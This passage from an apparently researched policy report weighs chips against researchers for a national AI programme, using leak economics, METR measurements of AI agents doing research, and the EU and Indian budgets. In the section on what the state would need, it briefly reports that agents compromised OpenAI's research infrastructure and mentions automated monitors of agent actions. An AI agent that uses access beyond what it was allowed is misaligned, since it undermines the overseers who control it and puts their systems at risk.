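Secrecy makes hiring harder. A senior researcher at one leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China. Some will have become US citizens, but if a programme excluded half of all candidates and its staff halved as a result, its research effort would fall by 19% in the middle case from the section on research inputs, and by more if chips are a poor substitute for people. Harris and Harris suggest expanding an existing scheme that lets US national laboratories give foreign staff limited access to classified work.

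The working conditions would put other researchers off. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Harris and Harris want new sites built far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, and personal phones and laptops inspected. They suspect many of the best researchers would come anyway because they see the work as a calling. China may already be imposing similar restrictions, since DeepSeek has reportedly made some employees hand in their passports.

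Secrecy also slows the researchers a programme does hire. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how researchers must wait for approval before they run experiments or use new tools. They may not be able to export enough data to analyse a result, they have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, and they see less of what other teams have found. They also can't freely use the newest AI models in their work, which holds them back more as those models improve. The essay still supports strict security.

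Situational Awareness suggests limiting the damage by placing restrictions only on the people who need the details. Aschenbrenner guesses that a few dozen people per laboratory need them for any one breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. Some trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

### How leaks change the return on research

Aschenbrenner thinks it is better to keep 90% of the normal pace of research and hold on to the results than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. The 10% slowdown is an illustration, not a measurement, but the trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose a programme working at full speed improves its compute efficiency fourfold a year, and its rival does no research of its own but copies each discovery after a delay:

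lead in compute efficiency = 4^(research speed × delay in years)

| Research speed | Delay before the rival uses a discovery | Programme's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 month | 1.12× |
| 100% | 3 months | 1.41× |
| 90% | 6 months | 1.87× |
| 90% | 12 months | 3.48× |
| 50% | 12 months | 2× |

Security that halves the pace of research is still worthwhile against a rival that only copies, if it lengthens the delay before copying from three months to a year. But if the rival does its own research at full speed, the slowdown compounds. After two years, a programme at 90% speed is 1.3 times less efficient than it would have been at full speed, and one at 50% speed is four times less efficient.

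Leaks also affect whether the next dollar should go to research or chips. In the opening section's example, $100 million of research raised efficiency by 0.2%, while the same money added 0.1% to a programme's $100 billion of chips. A government that only wants the best model it can build gets the full 0.2% whether or not the method leaks. One that wants to stay ahead of a rival should count only the gain the rival doesn't get. If half the gain leaks immediately, research adds 0.1% to the lead, the same as chips. If more than half leaks, chips are the better purchase.

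Harris and Harris go further and argue that without strong security, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. China would benefit as much if everything leaked and both countries could use it equally well. It could benefit more if it put the money it saved on research into chips.

Harris and Harris therefore want security in place before research speeds up. In the example above, security measures that cut the leaked share from half to a tenth, but slowed research by 10%, would raise the research dollar's contribution to the lead from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Research would again be a better purchase than chips, not counting the cost of the security.

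## Using AI systems in place of scarce researchers

A state that can't hire enough researchers could try buying chips to run AI agents that do research. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Given a research problem, it can write code, start an experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. Adding agents requires only more chips, so a ministry with a large cluster could run thousands without an exemption from the pay rules.

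How far AI agents could replace hiring depends on how much they discover per dollar and which parts of research still need people. Measurements from 2026 seem contradictory at first, partly because some cover agents working alone and others cover researchers who use agents.

### Agents and people on the same problem

In July 2026 METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is tiny by frontier standards, but Muon, an optimiser that contributors invented for it, is now widely used.

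METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors described six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because the contributors' own figures were higher. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the papers that contributors drew on and much of their thinking time.

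METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from the March 2026 record. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is the better buy only below that budget, because models make their cheapest discoveries early and then slow down.

The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, achieved nothing, and their apparent gains were random variation in timing. The two strongest models did better, but their horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

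| Model | Verified improvement | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |

At METR's central estimate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for this contest's exact finishing line. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which is less useful for other models. The maintainer really liked one change, in which GPT-5.5 found delays in its logs and reorganised how data reached the chips.

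METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect so far on progress in the speedrun. Both companies have released stronger models since. The agents also started from the contest's 78th record, which already included dozens of improvements by people and some by AI. Early in the contest, when contributors were mostly adapting known techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200. A new national programme would have plenty of this cheaper work to do.

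Anthropic's internal tests ask each new model to make a piece of training code run faster, and the results suggest that agents are good at this. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The starting code was presumably much less polished than the speedrun's.

### Most of the money went on experiments

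In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, and the agents themselves for the rest. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments. At $2 an hour per chip, using them for five days costs about $7,700, or 77% of a $10,000 run. METR thinks the agents used the chips wastefully and that a better setup would cost less.

When people worked on the same problem, by contrast, most of the cost was labour. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing and set 25 records between them, or about $240 to $320 a record. Their labour came to about $3,600 a record at METR's wage, so computing was less than a tenth of the total. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

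If experiments take 80% of the money, a ministry with $1 billion for agent research would spend $800 million on experiment compute and $200 million on running agents. Halving the price of running agents would save only 10% of the total, while halving the experiments they need would save 40%. A state that uses most of its chips to run agents and leaves few for their experiments would therefore waste most of the agents' labour.

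The share could be even higher at the frontier. A speedrun attempt takes under two minutes, but METR points out that the benefits of some pre-training changes may appear only after millions of dollars of training compute.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies mostly use agents alongside researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, more than the $976,000 a senior researcher earns.

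These figures measure use, not discoveries. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each, but the company notes that its compute has grown too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because it estimates how fast the models improved. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

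The estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to the website Globaia, and the measured speed-up falls to 1.4 when the trend includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same report.

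Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) made a rough estimate of how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and algorithms each supply two doublings of effective compute a year. If compute growth stays the same, going from four doublings a year to eight requires algorithms to supply six, three times as many as before. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

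Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same experiment compute takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then adjusted upwards to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally put the gain from the company's internal models at about 12 times.

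The weights matter a good deal here. Spending at MiniMax and Z.ai implied a weight of about 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labour. With those weights, a state that added no experiment compute would need ten times the research labour to double its pace of discovery, and 39 times to triple it.

### Solving problems and choosing them

AI agents do best when someone has already defined the problem and a way to score the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on reducing ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

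Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model available in August agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Both studies concern safety research, so they are only indirect evidence about research on compute efficiency.

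Globaia reports that Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude led work when it carried out most of the steps and staff approved the result. None of the 378 kinds of task was fully automated. In a similar exercise in June, Epoch AI judged that AI already led in writing code and launching training runs, while people still chose what to work on and how to allocate compute.

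AI systems often need human help even with well-defined work. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### When agents make up for a small team

If a state and a company with ten times its staff both adopt a tool that makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio of their output stays the same. AI agents help the state catch up only if they add labour that doesn't depend on how many people an organisation employs.

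The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows when this happens. It treats research as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. People have to do the remaining tasks, which limits the total however many agents there are:

research effort with unlimited agents = researchers ÷ (1 − share AI can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

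Here σ is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The paper's central value is 0.61.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a state has 100, and each can run agents equivalent to 9,000 researchers on the tasks AI can do. The model then gives the following totals, measured in researchers working without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Company | State | State's effort relative to the company's |
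|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 4,200 | 540 | 13% |
| 80% | 9,200 | 3,100 | 34% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 6,400 | 64% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9,100 | 91% |

When AI can do half the tasks, the state gets more than five times as much done but hardly gains on the company. Buying more chips for agents would help little, because even unlimited agents would raise the state's effort only from 540 to 590. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the number of researchers barely matters. If σ is 0, so that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, the state is still at 10% when AI can do 90% of the tasks.

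The share of research work that AI can do could rise quickly. The paper combines the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with data on how long research tasks take people. By its central estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Starting from 50%, two doublings would bring the share to 92% in under nine months. At the low end of the paper's range, each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work, and the share would reach 76% in the same time.

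This calculation assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. But choosing a research direction may take an expert just an hour, and the *TASTE* results suggest that models are still poor at it. If a task counts as automated only when no person is involved, Anthropic's share in August was zero.

In the paper's model, AI research can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Capability probably improves fast enough, but efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. If they hold, a state could buy one large cluster and let the AI agents running on it improve their own successors. Otherwise, it would have to keep adding chips or people to maintain the pace. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments,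 so a programme short of chips should expect less progress than these results suggest.

### What the state would need

The largest reported gains depend on models that a state may not have. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain with internal models, while open-weight models are three to ten months behind the frontier, as discussed in the previous section. Globaia estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 129 days. At that rate, agents three months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 60% as long as the best agents can, and agents ten months behind can handle tasks only about 20% as long.

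A government could seek a contract to use a company's unreleased models, but the company might not want to equip a competitor. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The government might therefore get the model without learning how the company's researchers use it.

Money would be less of a problem. If 500 researchers each used $7,000 of AI a day, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, the bill would be about $875 million a year. If that bill were 20% of the cost of agent research, as in a typical METR run, the experiments would cost another $3.5 billion. The total would be 4.4% of a $100 billion budget.

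The programme would still need people to choose the problems, help agents that get stuck and keep them under control. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A state that relied on agents for most of its research could lose most of its research workforce in a similar incident. Supervising agents doesn't necessarily take a large staff. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, and automated monitors check their actions and pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

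Agents may soon need less direction. Globaia reports that in November the AI Futures Project's six authors, whose organization published *AI 2027*, forecast that in 2027 an AI would match the research judgement of the best people at an AI company and do all of its coding. They based this partly on METR's estimate about Anthropic, so an error in that estimate would affect their forecast. A state that trusts the forecast has a reason to buy chips before it has the staff to use them all for research, since the same chips can do training runs now and run agents later.

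## How public programmes have divided their money

Public AI programmes have spent heavily on chips or computing time and mostly left companies and universities to supply the researchers. Compute accounts for a little under half of India's national AI budget and essentially all of the budget for the European Union's planned "gigafactories". These programmes are smaller than the hypothetical US one, and few aim at AGI, but they show how governments choose to divide actual budgets.

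### The CERN for AI proposal

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want a similar institution for advanced AI. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed that Europe spend €30–35 billion on one over three years. Its summary presents the whole sum as the price of "competitive compute", but a footnote shows that the money would also pay for staff.

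| Item | Assumption | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, with two AI chips each | €65,000 per unit | €13 billion | 41% |
| Connections between chips | Markups of 28% and 15% | €5 billion | 16% |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt | €6.5 billion | 21% |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| Maintenance and administration | None stated | €1 billion | 3% |
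| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | 14% |
| Total | | €31.5 billion | 100% |

(Some of these costs don't quite follow from the assumptions. The proposal's figures for power use and price give about €0.9 billion for energy, for example, but correcting that would barely change the staff share.)

MiniMax and Z.ai spend a larger share on staff, 25% to 28% excluding the cost of serving customers. Accounting explains part of the difference, because the European institution would buy its hardware outright and still own it after three years. If the hardware lasted four years and the budget counted only three quarters of its price, the institution's staff share would rise to about 18%.

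Juijn and colleagues give three reasons for spending so much on compute. Larger models generally perform better. The institution would also run three to ten research programmes at once, each on an approach companies have neglected, which takes more chips than running one. Finally, a large cluster would help attract academics who might otherwise join companies.

The budget is less lopsided than it looks. If the research programmes use most of the cluster for experiments, much of the €24.5 billion for hardware and buildings is research spending. The average pay of €500,000 is also far above normal public salaries. At the exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), it is about $570,000, which is more than junior researchers earn at OpenAI or Anthropic.

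The think tank published a more detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the richest developer would not necessarily win, but they kept the original budget, with about €25 billion for data centres. They paid more attention to hiring, and put freedom over pay and recruitment first among the legal requirements for the new institution. They cited the EU's AI Office, which had struggled to find a lead scientific adviser, as an example to avoid.

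### Europe's gigafactories

No government has founded a CERN for AI, but the European Commission has described its AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, dispute the comparison. They describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers, whereas CERN gathers researchers, money and equipment in one place.

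The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactory sites on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The €30 billion total consists of about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

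Most of the public money is still uncertain. The EU has firmly committed only around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on its next long-term budget.

Consortia of companies will build and run the EU's AI gigafactories, and EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing agency, and participating countries will buy computing time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Public bodies won't own the sites. In an earlier Q&A, EuroHPC JU let bidders choose between help with construction costs and a promise to buy computing time, but the final call offers only the promise.

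If public money buys chip time in proportion to its share of the €30 billion, the €2 billion that is firm or expected would buy time on about 40,000 of the 600,000 chips. Eighteen member states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, so many national research communities would share that time. Nobody is using it yet, and bidding is still open. The agency extended the deadline in November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 4 February 2027 as the last closing date.

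The EU's spending on people and data comes from other budgets and is harder to add up. One call in April 2026 offered up to €12.5 million over three years for better data and coordination, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). At the pay in the CERN for AI proposal, that would employ eight people. But this call is small, and the EU also funds AI research through Horizon Europe, its general science programme.

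Two older European efforts are much smaller. Juijn and colleagues report that the Commission planned to spend €800 million over three years on AI supercomputers through its AI Factories scheme. They also describe ALT-EDIC, in which 16 countries train models in their own languages on a total budget of less than €100 million. That is about €6 million per country, which they consider far too little to produce a competitive model. With so little money, each country would be short of both chips and researchers, however it divided its share.

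### India's published budget

India has published the most useful breakdown. In March 2024, its cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, or about $1.2 billion at the exchange rate implied by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. The split below comes from *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

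| Component | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Courses and fellowships | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safety, overheads and contingency | 123 | 1.2% |

Compute's true share may be higher, because money for developing models can also pay for chips. The largest award for a model went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which received about ₹989 crore of a ₹1,500 crore funding round (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls the award a grant, but IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists it as a compute subsidy. If the award came from the Innovation Centre's budget and BharatGen spent all of it on computing,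 compute would make up 54% of the Mission's budget.

India mostly subsidises the use of chips that private suppliers own. The start-up Sarvam AI received the largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s from the data-centre company Yotta. The state paid ₹98.68 crore of the project's ₹246.71 crore cost, or 40%, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The government's auctions produced an H100 price of about ₹140 an hour. At that price, the full project cost would pay for 17.6 million chip-hours, or six months on all 4,096 chips. On the hardware section's assumptions, a single training run of that length would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's training compute. Sarvam would also have needed chips for experiments, so its actual runs were presumably smaller.

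The companies and universities that receive support employ the researchers and keep the rights to their models. Private investors probably cover much of Sarvam's payroll. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The state was set to receive 1% to 2% of the company in return for the subsidised compute. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $11 million in the original project.

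The government selected 20 proposals for models under the Mission, and developers had released five of the models by July 2026, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. They include language models from Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, multilingual models from BharatGen and a speech model from Gnani.AI.

### The programmes compared

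The next table converts the budgets to dollars. For the CERN for AI proposal, compute includes energy.

| Programme | Total | Compute | Research and staff | Who does the research | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (proposed) | $35.9 billion over 3 years | $29.6 billion (83%) | $5.1 billion (14%) | Its own staff | None |
| EU gigafactories | $34.2 billion, two thirds of it private | Essentially all | None | Outside users | No sites chosen |
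| EU AI Factories | $0.9 billion over 3 years | Essentially all | None in this sum | Outside users | Part of a network of 19 sites |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion over 5 years | $0.5 billion (44%) | $0.2 billion (19%) for models, $0.1 billion (9%) for training people | Companies and universities | Five models released by July |

The columns measure slightly different things. The CERN for AI figure is mainly a purchase price, while India and the gigafactories pay for computing time at a price that includes the supplier's electricity, technicians and profit. India's courses and fellowships will train future researchers but don't fund research now. Its start-up finance fits neither column, because a company can spend it on chips or salaries.

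Some totals are also less certain than others. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission's budget, but the government has spent it slowly. It set aside ₹552 crore for 2024–25, cut that to ₹173 crore, then allocated ₹2,000 crore for the following year, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The table omits the US Genesis Mission because that programme funds many sciences, so its budget is of little help in deciding how to divide money for building a frontier model.

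### Why public money goes to hardware

Governments say they make these purchases to give researchers access to chips and to depend less on foreign companies. The design of the programmes suggests that the purchases also have more practical attractions, which officials don't usually mention.

Chips are easy to count. India set a target of 10,000 and later announced through the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, that it had reached 38,000. The EU can promise 100,000 chips at a site. Ministers have no comparable number for research, because a team of 500 might find several important methods or none.

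Compute is also easy to buy under public procurement rules. India asks suppliers to bid a price per chip-hour and uses the lowest bid as its benchmark. An auditor can check whether the state paid that price and received the hours. Research fits these rules less well, because choosing the cheapest researcher would make little sense and an auditor can't easily tell a worthwhile experiment that failed from a waste of money.

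Compute subsidies also avoid the pay rules that make it hard for governments to hire researchers. Sarvam can pay its staff whatever its investors will accept, even though the state helps pay for its chips. By contrast, the proposed CERN for AI would need a legal structure that lets it offer high salaries.

Hardware keeps some of its value if a project fails. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe could recover most of its investment by renting the clusters to companies and academics. This is an advantage over salaries, but chips lose value quickly, so the state would have to find renters soon.

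Unstable budgets do more harm to staff retention than to hardware purchases. Lockwood, who left a US public computing centre and later joined Microsoft, argues in personal notes that swings of even 8% in public science budgets make it harder to retain talent. A government can place a chip order a year late, but researchers who lose their funding may take other jobs.

Data centres are also politically attractive because they bring construction work and prestige to the places that host them. Juijn and colleagues expected member states to press for hardware in every participating country. They warned that spreading the chips out would make training less efficient, because chips have to exchange data quickly. They recommended no more than five sites, but the Commission's call allows seven.

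Public programmes don't always spend most of their money on hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US testing centre, which doesn't build models, needs only about 7% of its budget for compute.

### Whether researchers use the chips

The best defence of these budgets is that public researchers have had very little compute. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from older generations. Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Juijn and colleagues also cite figures showing that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13% had left for the United States. They blame the lack of compute for some of these departures, but American salaries are also higher, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

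*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) calls access to compute the country's major constraint. It says India has chips, skills and capital, but that these are unevenly distributed. It recommends using the smallest model that can do a job and sharing public infrastructure, so it is only partly a case for buying more chips.

Critics reply that chips are of little use without teams to run experiments on them, and India provides some evidence for this. A senior official told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026) that there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India. At the suppliers' request, the government agreed to let them sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand grows.

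Official figures also suggest low use, although they are incomplete. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 chips could supply that in ten days. The figure almost certainly leaves out the model developers, since Sarvam's project alone would come to 17.6 million hours at ₹140 an hour. If BharatGen spent its whole award at the same price, it would use another 71 million. With both included, the total is about 98 million hours, which would keep the 38,000 chips busy for three and a half months. The other model developers would add more, and suppliers may also have private customers, so this total does not show how many chips are idle.

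India's low uptake may also have causes other than a lack of researchers. Some of the available chips may be the wrong type, the application process may be slow, or a project may need thousands of linked chips when the supplier can offer only a few hundred. Some teams can therefore be short of chips while the country as a whole has a surplus. Sarvam's 4,096 chips were about a ninth of the 38,000 that India later had, and few other Indian organisations could have used so many at once.

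The government's response protects the suppliers more than it helps researchers. In its latest round, which covers 10,000 more chips, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as researchers apply. Buying every hour at the earlier average price of ₹115 would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget. The ministry must therefore expect to pay less for the chips, to use them less than full-time, or to receive extra money. The state will bear the loss if too few researchers apply. The EU would take on a similar risk by guaranteeing to buy time at the gigafactories.

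Some critics would rather spend the money on data. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), published in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, argues that companies will make compute cheaper whether or not India pays them, so a subsidy only brings the lower prices forward by a few years. India's advantage is its many languages, but datasets receive less than a twentieth of the funding that compute does. This criticism fits the evidence that better data produced much of the recent gain in efficiency. It is more convincing for a country that wants useful models in its own languages than for one that wants to reach the frontier, where training runs have grown faster than chip prices have fallen.

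Others think the number of chips a government hands out is a poor measure of success. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, judge India's policy by whether it creates an industry with many kinds of AI company. They wrote in November 2026, after the company Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. Sarvam had used public compute to build its own models but still saw a business in offering customers other developers' models.

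## Calculating the best split

The best share for research depends on the size of the budget, how much existing research the state can use for free, and how quickly further research produces gains. The simple model below shows how these three quantities combine. It is an original illustration, not a published estimate, and most of its inputs are round numbers in billions of dollars.

### A model of one training run

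A programme has a budget B for one final training run and the research leading up to it. It spends h on hardware for the final run and s on research, so h + s = B. Research includes people, data and the compute used for experiments.

The programme can already use the accessible research stock, S, without paying for it again. Effective compute is then proportional to:

h × (1 + s/S)^r

Here r is the returns to research, defined in the opening section. If the programme does no research, it trains its model with existing methods and the bracket equals 1.

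The bracket comes from the research production function in the section on research inputs. If there is no penalty for doing research in parallel (λ = 1), A^(1 − φ) grows in proportion to cumulative research, so efficiency grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power r = 1/(1 − φ). The programme raises cumulative research from S to S + s, a factor of 1 + s/S.

To find the best split, compare the next dollar on each side. A small extra amount of hardware raises effective compute in proportion to 1/h, and the same amount of research raises it in proportion to r/(S + s). If research adds more, the programme should move money from chips to research until the two are equal:

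r/(S + s) = 1/h

Replacing h with B − s and solving gives:

best research share = (r − S/B)/(1 + r)

The result is negative when r is below S/B. The best share for research is then zero, because even the first dollar of research adds less than another dollar of chips.

### Why "half of progress" does not mean half of the budget

Suppose r is 1, the budget is $100 billion and the accessible stock is $50 billion. The formula gives a research share of (1 − 0.5)/2, or 25%. The next table gives effective compute in billions of dollars of chips running existing methods, so 112.5 means the programme does as well as one that spent $112.5 billion on chips and nothing on research.

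| Research spending | Effective compute | Gain from the next $1 billion of chips | Gain from the next $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 108 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 112.5 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 108 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

An even split does no better than spending everything on hardware, because the research doubles efficiency but the programme has only half as many chips.

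The claim that algorithms supply half of progress refers to an average over everyone's past spending. Much of the efficiency which that spending produced is already available to the programme before it spends anything, so its own budget can buy only further improvements. At an even split, the next billion dollars of research adds only half as much as the next billion of chips, regardless of what research achieved in the past.

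When r is 1, an even split is best only if S is zero, which would mean the programme had to rediscover everything itself. For any accessible stock S, an even split is best only if r equals 1 + 2S/B, which is 2 in this example.

A budget office can't work out r from the claim that algorithms supply half of progress. Suppose training compute and efficiency both grow fourfold a year, so that the claim is true. If cumulative research also grows fourfold, r is 1 and the best research share for the $100 billion programme is 25%. If it only doubles, r is 2 and the best share is 50%. If it grows tenfold, r is 0.6 and the best share is 6%.

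### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains r with a toy example in which research consists of writing papers. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, so each doubling takes three times as much work as the last. Then r is about 0.63. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, r would be about 1.7, and if it took twice as much, r would be 1.

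Forethought and most others who estimate r want to know whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own development on a fixed number of chips, for which the threshold is an r of 1. For a budget office, the threshold is S/B, which is only 0.5 for a $100 billion programme with a $50 billion stock. Research can therefore be worth funding even if its returns are too low for an "intelligence explosion".

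The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured research by the number of tests per day, and efficiency by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. From 255 measurements of progress, it estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

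Erdil and colleagues also tried the common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, so the shortcut gives 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The AI estimates could have a similar error, because researchers usually have only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues combined one such rate with the number of people publishing papers and got 1.44, while the shortcut gives 1.45. If the shortcut were as far off there as in chess, the true value would be about 0.5.

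Results for other kinds of software vary widely. Erdil and colleagues found an r of 1.08 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. They found an r of only about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy, and the data were too weak to confirm that the number of researchers had any effect.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research on language models. The first, a count of published papers on language processing, gives an r of 1.89, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in transformers, which draw heavily on work in computer vision.

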